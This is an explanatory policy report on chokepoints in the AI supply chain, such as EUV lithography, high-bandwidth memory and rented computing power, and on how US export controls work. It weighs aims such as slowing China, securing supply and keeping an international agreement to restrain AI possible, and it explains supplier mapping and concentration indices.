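# Identifying the chokepoints in AI supply that democracies need to control

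## What a chokepoint is and how AI is produced

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Chipmakers need it to mass-produce the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in an AI system. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines. ASML's *Our products* calls the technology "unique to ASML", and no rival disputes this. A single machine can cost nearly $400 million, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In 2019 the Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block sales of EUV machines to China, and none has gone there.

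China has money and engineers to put toward the problem, but it lacks time. According to IAPS, ASML needed €6 billion and 17 years of research and development to bring EUV to market. EUV is therefore an example of a chokepoint, an input with a dominant supplier that its users cannot replace in the time that matters. The input may be a machine, a material, a piece of software or a service. The relevant length of time depends on what the supplier's government is trying to do, since a substitute that takes three years to build is no help in a sudden crisis but may be good enough for a country planning a decade ahead.

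Other definitions come close to this one. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), an article in the IMF's magazine, requires that the supplier provide a dominant share of the input used in the target's economy and that alternatives be hard to find. An older brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the word to inputs that China needed for advanced chips and could then get only from the United States and its allies. This definition treats a group of countries as a single supplier, which works only as long as they all refuse to sell.

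### A large share is not enough

Market share is the easiest measure to look up, but it can overstate or understate a country's control over supply. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* found, using industry data from about 2021, that Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the equipment that moves silicon discs around a chip factory. But this equipment is fairly simple, and the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make it, so a customer that Japan refused could probably find another supplier or help one grow. Design software is harder to judge. American firms had 96% of that market, yet China and several other countries still design many chips, and software is easier to move across a border than a machine.

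A small rival supplier can take away a lot of leverage. Clayton and colleagues argue that the difference between controlling 95% and 85% of an input is much bigger than it looks, because the supply available elsewhere triples, from 5%, which leaves the target almost no alternative, to 15%, which may be enough for a medium-sized economy. They give an example from finance, where Russia built up its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it seized Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the 2022 sanctions hurt less than expected.

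Factories may not behave like banks here, because a rival machine-builder cannot take on new customers as quickly as a payment network can. The alternative also has to be one the buyer can use. In Lin's data, the Japanese firm Nikon made about 9% of the world's immersion DUV scanners (older lithography machines that print with deep-ultraviolet light through a film of water), and ASML made the rest. Japan restricts exports of these machines too, so China's access to Nikon's scanners depends on the Japanese government.

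### Holding a chokepoint and depending on one

A supplier that others cannot do without may depend on others just as much. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 counts 5,100 suppliers. One of them, the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, is the sole source of its optics, according to a personal essay on longform.social that cites the same report. ASML also needs its customers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that a third of the machines ASML sold in 2025, by number, went to China, mostly older types for less advanced chips. So the Dutch government can stop a sale, but ASML loses revenue when it does.

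Two states can each control something the other needs. In September 2025 the United States issued a rule extending its export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. It then suspended the rule in exchange for China suspending its own restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the exchange as part of a wider trade truce. A list of the chokepoints that democracies hold is therefore incomplete without those that other states hold over them.

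### From ore to model

AI production starts with minerals. Chips need very pure silicon and small amounts of metals such as gallium and germanium. China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths.

AI production needs electricity at chip factories and, in much larger amounts, at data centres. The suppliers are mostly local utilities, so foreign control is rarely a concern, but a shortage still stops work. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warns in the company's 2025 report that world electricity supply is not growing fast enough to meet the demand implied by current AI models.

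The factory costs $10–20 billion, and chipmaking machines account for 70–80% of that, according to IAPS. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, lead in machines that lay down thin films of material. ASML leads in those that print the pattern. The two American firms, along with Tokyo Electron and Screen of Japan, lead in those that carve the pattern in and clean up afterwards.

Chip design is a separate business. In the United States, Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Huawei designs them in China. Designers use specialised software, most of it American, and often license ready-made circuit designs from Arm, a Japanese-owned British company.

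Fabrication turns the design into a physical chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Its main competitors in advanced chipmaking are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. China's SMIC is a few generations behind and uses older lithography machines.

An accelerator also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the logic chip and the memory into one part, and TSMC does much of this itself in Taiwan.

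Data centres run thousands of accelerators together. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the largest, and they rent out computing power to customers who may be on another continent. This is called remote access, because customers receive the results while the chips stay in the data centre.

The chain ends with the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build them in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Mistral AI in France. ASML, at the other end of the chain, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in 2025 and holds about 11% of it. Skilled people and the institutions that write the rules have no single place in this order because every step needs them.

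### How an export control works

A government that wants to use its position in this chain against a foreign buyer usually does so through an export control, a law that requires a licence before listed goods, software or knowledge can go to certain countries or users. The American system has the widest reach. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

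An exporter first has to establish whether an item falls under the rules. Under BIS's *Part 734*, they cover everything inside the United States and all goods of US origin wherever they are. Published information and software are excluded, so a journal article can be exported freely, but an unpublished design may be restricted. An item that falls under the rules does not necessarily need a licence. To find out, the exporter looks up the item in the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical features, and checks the entry against the destination.

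If a licence is necessary, the outcome depends on BIS's policy for reviewing applications, which BIS can change without changing the list. In January 2026 it did so for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 accelerator and chips of similar or lower power (BIS, 2026). Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews their applications case by case instead of applying a presumption of denial, provided they meet certain conditions, such as certifying that there is enough supply in the United States.

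Export controls also depend on who the buyer is and what it will do with the item. BIS keeps an Entity List of firms, including Huawei, to which exporters may not send even ordinary chipmaking equipment without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that because the list covers firms by name, a subsidiary with a different name has traditionally escaped it. The suspended rule of September 2025 would extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed firms together own at least half, for example through stakes of 30% and 20%. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays the rule until 10 January 2027. Under end-use controls, a machine that otherwise needs no licence may need one if the buyer is likely to make advanced chips with it.

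American law also covers some goods made in other countries, in two ways. The first depends on how much of a product's value comes from controlled American parts. Suppose a foreign factory builds a $100 million machine that contains $20 million of these parts. The threshold is ordinarily 25%, so US rules don't cover the machine for most destinations. For Iran and a few other countries the threshold is 10%, so the rules apply. For certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China there is no threshold, so a single American chip in the electronics can be enough to bring a machine under US rules, unless another provision exempts the shipment.

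The other route depends on how the factory made the goods. Under the foreign direct product rules, an item that contains no American parts can still fall under US law if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Most of these rules apply only to certain destinations or buyers, but the BIS rule for advanced AI chips covers "any location worldwide". An Nvidia accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan therefore stays under American jurisdiction when a firm in Singapore sells it to one in Malaysia.

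The rules on whether that sale needs a licence changed on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop buyers from getting around the limits on shipping chips by renting them in third countries.

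US export controls apply legally to more activity than the US can police in practice. BIS officials cannot inspect a factory in China without permission from the Chinese authorities, and IAPS reports that Huawei has used networks of affiliated companies to obtain older but still very capable lithography machines. Much also depends on other governments, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own control laws. More than forty states coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member, so new controls are hard to agree there.

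### Where the idea comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman made the basic argument in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. He had studied how Nazi Germany arranged its trade between the wars to gain leverage over its neighbours. He argued that trade benefits both sides, but not necessarily equally, and that a country that can bear to lose the trade has political power over one that cannot, even if neither cheats the other.

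Hirschman's argument concerns a pair of countries. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) applies it to networks. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to route their business through a few central hubs, because it is cheaper and newcomers join where everyone else already is. Nobody designs the hubs as weapons, but a state with jurisdiction over one can use it in two ways. It can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard can see every cell.

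Their two cases show why a hub's location is not enough. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies, acting together, could both read the traffic and shut a country out. On the internet, the United States could gather information without anyone's consent, but it had no domestic institutions that could demand that other states be cut off. A state needs legal power over the hub, along with an agency and a body of law suited to the particular use.

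The theory does not fit every step of AI production equally well. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that many suppliers sell without a shared network. An EUV machine is not much of a hub either. A country that cannot buy one is in something like the position Hirschman described, needing a good it cannot get elsewhere. The theory fits data centres better, because their operators can refuse customers and can also see who is renting, how much and for how long. A government may come to value this information more than the power to refuse.

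### What to ask of each candidate

Any input in the chain could be proposed as a chokepoint, but the case for controlling it depends on the answers to four questions. One is what the control is for. CSET wanted to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips while still allowing most civilian sales. A government might instead want to secure its own supplies, or to prevent an authoritarian monopoly, in which one non-democratic state can decide alone who gets an input. Controlling the same machine or metal may serve one of these purposes but not another.

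Another factor is dependence, which means, from the refused buyer's point of view, how much users would lose if a supplier refused to sell, how soon they would lose it, and what they could use instead.

The holder of a chokepoint must also be able to keep control of it once others know it may be used. Clayton and colleagues used language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to the American chip controls by doing more research and development at home. A control gives its targets a reason to make it obsolete, so the holder has to judge whether they can do so before the control has served its purpose.

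Last, someone has to control the chokepoint, whether a company, one government or several governments that must agree. Democratic control here means control by one or more democratic states, which does not guarantee that voters, courts or parliaments have much say. For example, the 2018 Act allows BIS to change its restrictions on foreign buyers by a final rule, without prior notice or public comment.

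## Deciding what the control is for

A government has to settle on an aim before it can say which inputs are critical, because two officials with different aims could draw up different lists of chokepoints and both be right. An official who wants to slow China's AI would start with EUV machines. One who fears that American chip plants will run out of materials would start with gallium and give little thought to EUV machines, since the Netherlands isn't threatening to stop selling them to the United States.

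### Four aims

Slowing a rival's AI means that the rival gets weaker systems than it otherwise would, or gets the same systems later. A government with this aim looks for inputs that democracies hold and the rival cannot soon replace, such as EUV machines, AI accelerators, HBM and rented computing power. CEPA's *From Washington to Veldhoven* (2026), a think tank's account of a private roundtable, describes the EUV controls as a major limit on China's capacity to make advanced chips. It adds that halving the computing power China can gather would be "a major win".

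Securing one's own supply means being able to carry on if a foreign government stops selling, so the critical inputs are the ones other countries hold. These include China's gallium and rare earths, and TSMC's plants in Taiwan, a friendly democracy that a Chinese blockade could cut off. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that American data centres also rely on many Chinese components. A country can protect its supply with stockpiles and second suppliers, but not by refusing to sell things to China.

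Preventing an authoritarian monopoly takes more than that. If the United States stored several years' worth of gallium, its chipmakers would be safe, but China could still decide which other countries got any. Ending the monopoly requires someone else to produce gallium and sell it widely, though no democracy has to dominate the market. A government with this aim also has to watch for new monopolies. Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and NDTV reports that the US government scrambled to make a counteroffer.

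The remaining aim is to keep the ability to restrain dangerous AI by agreement. Governments may one day want to limit the training of powerful models and check that other countries comply. That is easier if a few plants make the advanced chips and the chips are kept in a few large data centres whose owners would let inspectors in.

These aims can conflict. A second source of advanced chips outside Taiwan makes supply more secure, but it gives inspectors another place to watch. The conflict is sharper over renting. A government trying to slow China would stop Chinese companies from renting American accelerators abroad, while one preparing for inspections might prefer that they rent chips rather than buy them, because rented chips stay where someone can count them.

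### The case for denial

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, traces the American argument over export controls to a disagreement about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has a short time to use its advantage in computing power. Their opponents expect AI to keep improving in the ordinary way, with no point at which the leader becomes impossible to catch.

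Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for denial as part of a case for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree to limit the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also wants to hold China back, because he thinks democracies can safely slow down only if they are ahead. According to NDTV, he asks policymakers to avoid selling China advanced chips and to stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's). *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), a hostile article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his estimate that such measures would widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years".

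Amodei (2026) keeps the same position in his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He wants the United States to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He also backs three bills in Congress on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

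The case depends on four premises: that advanced AI gives decisive power, that computing power limits who can build it, that the present lead is temporary, and that democracies would use the lead better.

Decisive power is the hardest of these to establish. Amodei writes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. If that process ran without people, he argues, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close. Rhodium Group thinks AI can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models becomes military dominance when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control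 an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

China may not need the best model, either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting models that are a year or two behind and putting them into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. A government can keep accelerators away from a foreign army without settling any of this, but it has to settle it before giving up most of the chip trade with China, because a modest military advantage might not be worth the lost trade.

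There is better evidence that computing power limits Chinese AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said that whether Chinese companies kept making near-frontier models depended on how many chips they could get. Brookings finds that China's best models trail American ones by several months or more, and that its AI companies lack computing power both because of export controls and because they have less money. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Lifting the controls would therefore not end the shortage. China's own chips are also far from filling the gap. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cited an analysis putting Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

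A shortage of chips delays developers less than those percentages suggest, because they keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in anywhere from about seven months to about two years. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, while CEPA puts the actual American lead in models at six to eight months. Smuggled chips and distillation probably account for some of the difference.

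Both camps can accept that the lead is temporary and still disagree about how to use it. Several people at CEPA's roundtable put China about two years behind in chipmaking equipment, while others thought it was a decade behind in EUV. Both could be right, since EUV is only one kind of equipment. If AI becomes decisive within five years, such a delay could cover the period that matters. If it doesn't, the United States will have used up its leverage and may face a China with its own chip industry. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement widens the American advantage in 2027, but by 2030 the result depends mostly on how fast China expands its chip production.

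The premise that democracies would use the lead better rests partly on their institutions. Anthropic warns that authoritarian governments could set the rules and use the best models for "automated repression at scale". That is a reasonable fear, and a government that can lose an election has at least some reason to hold back. But private companies would hold much of an American lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees too much power in the hands of one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

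Amodei also expects democracies to use some of their lead to develop AI more cautiously, but they may not. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Donald Trump dismissed efforts to slow AI down as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Democracies could instead use a lead won through export controls to develop AI faster.

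### Selling to keep China dependent

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, is the best-known opponent of tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, he and others in technology see recursive self-improvement as another step in normal progress. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power.

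If they are right about the pace of progress, a delay doesn't have to produce results by a particular date, and the long run matters more. A Chinese company that buys American accelerators writes its software for them and trains its engineers on them. It also buys less from Huawei, which needs revenue to develop better chips. The sales fund American research, and as long as they continue, the US government can threaten to cut them off. Refusing to sell gives up these advantages and leaves Chinese chipmakers with a large home market whose buyers have few other suppliers.

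Denial also invites retaliation. According to NDTV, Washington's main difficulty is restraining China without provoking new limits on rare earths, which are used in guided missiles and drones. CEPA reports that the United States also relies on China for medicines, chemicals and machine tools, and that Europe has felt Chinese retaliation more deeply.

But selling chips to China keeps it dependent only if it is willing to buy them. Washington has been open to selling Nvidia's H200, and NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided the chip to develop its own industry. Some people at CEPA's roundtable thought Xi Jinping was making a mistake that the United States should not try to correct, because it reduces Chinese pressure for American chips and gives Washington time to tighten controls. If Beijing will pursue self-reliance regardless, selling chips won't prevent it, and denying them is not its main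 cause. Chinese companies seem less committed to self-reliance than their government. Some of them smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, so there is still some dependence that the United States could lose.

Huang's reasoning works best for rented chips, because the supplier can end the customer's access at any time. A chip that a Chinese company has bought will keep working for years. An EUV machine would let China make its own advanced chips, reducing its dependence. His argument about chips therefore gives a good reason to withhold the machines, and CSET's older proposal combined the two policies in roughly this way.

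### When containment pays

Refusing to sell costs money, so a government needs to know what it gets in return. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two dominant powers, the United States and China, which trade with each other and compete for influence elsewhere. Each has an upstream good, such as chips, and a downstream industry, such as AI services, that uses chips from both powers. Some countries can use only one power's services. Others, which the paper calls boundary countries, use both.

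Each power first sets a tax or subsidy on its exports to the other. It then threatens to cut other countries off from its AI services unless they make payments or political concessions, or change how much they buy from each power. Production and trade follow. A boundary country will concede no more than it would lose from a cut-off, and that loss depends on how good the alternative is.

A simplified version of the model shows why this matters. Let *a* be how much more than its price the first unit of American AI services is worth to the boundary country, and let *b* be the same for Chinese services. Let *k* measure how far one can replace the other, from 0 for entirely separate uses to almost 1 for near-perfect substitutes. Suppose that prices stay fixed, that neither power has yet made any demands, and that each further unit of a service is worth 1 less than the one before. For a country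 that buys from both powers, the loss from an American cut-off is then:

(*a* − *kb*)² / (2 × (1 − *k*²))

With *a* at 10 and *k* at 0.5, the loss is 24 when *b* is 8 and about 33 when *b* is 6. The United States can therefore demand more if it makes Chinese services less attractive, for instance by withholding chips. When *k* is 0, the loss is 50 regardless of *b*, so the United States gains nothing by weakening Chinese AI and does better to sell chips for profit.

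Clayton and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the full model. Containment benefits a power when its services and its rival's are close substitutes, especially if its own are more valuable. When the services have largely separate uses, the powers accommodate each other, and each may even encourage other countries to buy its rival's services, because the rival then needs more chips from it. America's incentive to contain China should therefore grow as Chinese models improve. KPBS reports that these models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

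The model cannot settle the dispute with Huang, because it assumes that each power has a fixed stock of chips and that its AI industry needs American and Chinese chips in fixed proportions. Chinese companies in the model therefore can't respond to a refusal by replacing American chips with domestic ones. If they could, containment would probably look worse over a long period.

In the model, the reward for containment is power over third countries, which is also a motive governments seldom admit to. It is not one of the four aims, and a government could pursue it while talking only about safety. Clayton and colleagues find that rivalry can still benefit boundary countries, because each power offers an alternative to the other and their demands partly cancel out. Accommodation between the two powers can leave these countries worse off.

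### Keeping restraint possible

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that governments may decide to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. He describes an agreement under which states would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips to make sure they go nowhere else. States would inspect one another. People could keep using existing models.

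The agreement focuses on training because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, copies are easy to hide, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. New high-end chips are much easier to track because they depend on few plants and suppliers. Barnett calls this concentration "a governance asset". He wants export controls on chipmaking equipment to preserve it, and he wants small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.

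Better training methods could defeat the plan by making small, unmonitored groups of chips enough, and Barnett considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. He also concedes that nobody knows how much spread is too much. He therefore recommends acting early, which means accepting some of the drawbacks before anyone knows whether they were necessary.

China's own chip industry is a further difficulty, because an agreement would have to include China. Export controls keep chipmaking concentrated in the short term, but they could lead China to build a complete supply chain. Inspectors would then have two chains to watch, one of them designed to be free of foreign control.

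Hostility might also make an agreement less likely. China's foreign ministry said in response to Amodei's September essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the adviser notes that the study did not cover political leaders. Later that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his second essay. A hotline requires much less of either government than letting inspectors into a chip plant. The START treaties, which Barnett cites, are a better precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive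 monitoring of nuclear sites under them despite deep mistrust.

### Which states count as democratic

A test of regime type would count a state as democratic if the opposition can win power in free elections and the courts can overrule the government. Most states are easy to classify, but some important ones, such as India, are not. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates political systems, has for several years classed India as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit calls it a flawed democracy. A country's rating can also change from year to year during the decades that a chip plant lasts.

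American export law doesn't use such a test. BIS's rules on AI chips rely heavily on Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia and Iran, but also Iraq and Lebanon, which hold contested elections, and it leaves out Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies. The licence requirements that BIS introduced in November 2026 for five more countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, are based on where chips might go rather than on how those countries are governed. Rhodium Group describes them as having a high risk of diversion, meaning that chips sent there may end up with Chinese users.

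BIS wrote both lists to keep goods from particular users, so neither is a mistake. But they would be a poor guide to preventing an authoritarian monopoly, because that aim depends on regime type. Regime type is less useful for the other aims. A government trying to slow a rival has to name the rival. One that wants secure supplies should ask whether a supplier has cut off customers before, since democracies do this too. For an agreement to restrain AI, Barnett would let chipmaking equipment spread only to jurisdictions "likely to comply with some future verification regime". An autocracy that admits inspectors would therefore qualify for equipment denied to a democracy that refuses them.

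## Mapping suppliers and measuring dependence

A government that has settled on an aim can start looking for the suppliers that matter to it. It needs to know who supplies whom, and how much a buyer would lose if a supplier stopped selling.

### Drawing the map

Mapping suppliers starts with an end product, and "artificial intelligence" is too vague to be one. VerWey (2023), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, cites a count of at least 78 recent lists of emerging technologies and thinks that a list that only names AI is of little use to policymakers. The right end product depends on the government's aim. A government that wants to slow a rival's training of large models could start with a working AI accelerator in a data centre. One that worries about its hospitals losing an AI service would start with that service and soon trace its dependence on electricity and cloud contracts.

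The next task is to divide production into steps at which users would struggle to find a substitute. "Chipmaking equipment" is too broad, because a factory that has lost its lithography machines can't print patterns with an etching machine. Even a single company can be too broad a category, because one of its products may be a potent chokepoint while customers can easily replace the others, as Mertens points out in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*. For example, ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, but in Lin's data Nikon had 43% of the market for dry ArF scanners, an older type.

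For each step, the analyst lists the suppliers by headquarters and again by place of production, because the two can be in different countries. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the whole AI supply chain, puts the leading firm's share of AI accelerators at 86%. That firm is Nvidia, so a list by headquarters places control in the United States. But the study also finds that 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication takes place in Taiwan. The US government can forbid Nvidia to sell to a customer, but it can't keep TSMC's plants in Taiwan supplied during a Chinese blockade. A supplier's owner may be in yet another country, as with Japanese-owned Arm. Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026), in *Critical Conditions*, a Hoover Institution essay, suggest that analysts also ask how each firm finances itself, who owns the patents and designs it needs, and on what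 terms it can use them.

Then the analyst does the same for the suppliers' suppliers. In testimony to a US congressional commission, VerWey (2022) used the example of an aircraft. The manufacturer buys avionics from a first-tier supplier, which buys electronic assemblies from a second-tier supplier. The third tier makes the circuit boards and chips in those assemblies, the fourth makes the equipment that produces them, and the fifth supplies raw materials such as silicon. Each tier is harder to map than the one above it, partly because companies usually know their own suppliers better than they know their suppliers' suppliers.

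One branch of the map for an AI accelerator runs from Nvidia to TSMC, then to ASML and its German optics supplier. Another runs from TSMC to the makers of "tracks", the machines that coat a wafer with light-sensitive chemicals before printing. Lin found that two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, had 96% of the market for advanced tracks. These two short branches span five countries. An analyst can stop following a branch once it reaches a point with plenty of independent suppliers that could replace one another in the time available.

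Some branches of a supply chain lead back to the same country. Bromley and colleagues note that if a country restricts exports of a mineral, the damage is greater when its customers also depend on it for the equipment to refine that mineral. If one office maps minerals and another maps machines, both could miss this overlap.

The map should also cover customers. A product with a large civilian market is easier for an army to obtain in a crisis than one that only armies buy, because more of it exists.

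### Where the data come from

The most detailed public data on chipmaking are in the Supply Chain Explorer, an online tool from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory. It breaks production into narrow steps, highlights those that a few countries dominate, and describes how valuable and complex each input is. The descriptions matter as much as the market shares, because a dominant share doesn't always create a chokepoint. The Swedish firm Mycronic, for example, made 97% of laser tools that draw circuit patterns without a mask, but these tools are too slow for mass production, and people use them mainly for prototypes and small batches. The Explorer data that Lin used are about five years old, so they are better for identifying the steps in production than for telling who leads in them now.

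Trade statistics are more recent and cover nearly every country, but their categories are much broader. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) combine data on goods trade, services trade and domestic production to estimate how much power the United States and China have over other economies. They acknowledge that broad sectors can hide narrower inputs, such as rare earths, in which China may have a very high share. Their estimates also leave out Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam sells to the United States.

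Company filings name suppliers and give sales figures, and they reveal ASML's thousands of suppliers. But firms keep much of this information secret. According to VerWey, the information policymakers want is generally public but often technical, scattered and badly organised, and some of it is proprietary. Bromley and colleagues warn that firms seeking subsidies exaggerate how critical their products are, while foreign firms and governments that want to keep selling understate it. A claim that a supplier is irreplaceable is therefore more convincing when it comes from a customer.

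In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published an unusually detailed account of China's dependencies. Its articles covered 35 technologies that Chinese industry had to import because domestic versions were too poor or too few. CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021) translates the education ministry's summary of the series. The list begins with lithography machines, the best of which worked at 90 nanometres if made in China and about a dozen if made abroad. Chips are second, and chip design software, where Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor had 70% of world revenue, appears later. Much of the rest has little to do with AI, including housings for aircraft engines, steel for bearings and cutters for maintaining railway tracks.

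The list is valuable because it is written from the buyer's perspective and often names the foreign supplier. CSET studied the original articles and found that the most acute dependencies were on one or a few companies in the United States and other democracies. It also found that inventions from Chinese universities often never reached the market, and that Chinese firms often chose foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, even when the government wanted them to buy Chinese. A high import share can overstate dependence, because some of these buyers had a worse domestic product available and would presumably have used it if they had to.

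The list's entry on photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits, has a heading that refers to the semiconductor industry, but its summary is mostly about photoresists for LCD screens. An analyst who copied the heading into a map of chipmaking would include the wrong product.

Even a correct list of products can miss what makes them hard to replace. The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese industry, describes China's attempt to make its own tips for ballpoint pens. The science ministry launched a research project in 2011, and a steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of state money. But pen makers were reluctant to use the new balls because they didn't work well with the makers' Swiss machine tools or with the ink imported from Japan and Germany. China reportedly still imports about 80% of its ballpoints. Replacing the balls would have meant replacing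 the tools and ink too, which a list entry for "ballpoint tips" wouldn't show.

These sources mostly record what firms sell and buy. They contain little evidence of threats, because when a threat works, the target gives in and the goods keep moving. In *Chokepoints*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2025) use language models to search large bodies of text for signs of economic pressure, including measures that governments threatened but never took. They identify the governments and firms involved and the tools used, and find that firms respond differently to a threat than to a policy in force. In the earnings calls and analysts' reports they studied, Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China. The method is better at detecting pressure than at measuring dependence, because executives choose their words for investors and many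 small suppliers are privately held and hold no earnings calls.

Comparing sources can reveal problems in all of them. For chip design software, Lin gives American firms 96% of the market, while Akimitsu gives the top three firms 74%. They can both be right if smaller American firms sell most of the rest, but the gap is wide enough that an analyst should check what each counted as design software and for which year.

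### The concentration index

The concentration index (HHI) condenses a list of market shares into one number. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the suppliers' shares, written as fractions, then:

HHI = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. In high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix has about 57% of the market, Samsung 22% and Micron 21%, so the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Squaring gives the largest supplier extra weight, so SK Hynix accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about 2.4.

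Those authorities apply the index to companies. Hirschman devised it in 1945 to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few partners, and counting countries is often more useful for chokepoints. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so by country the calculation for memory becomes 79² + 21², or about 6,700. If South Korea and the United States agreed to refuse a buyer, and kept to the agreement, they would act as a single supplier and the index would be 10,000. All three calculations describe the same market and differ only in who is assumed to decide whether to sell.

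The index also takes no account of how easily a buyer could do without the product. Mycronic's laser tools would score at least 9,400.

### Measuring the whole chain

Researchers had mostly studied concentration in minerals, chips and cloud services separately and in different units. Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York, put them on one scale, using the latest figures available in July 2026. Where a source gives only a combined total for the small suppliers, the calculation leaves out their squared shares, so the result is a lower bound.

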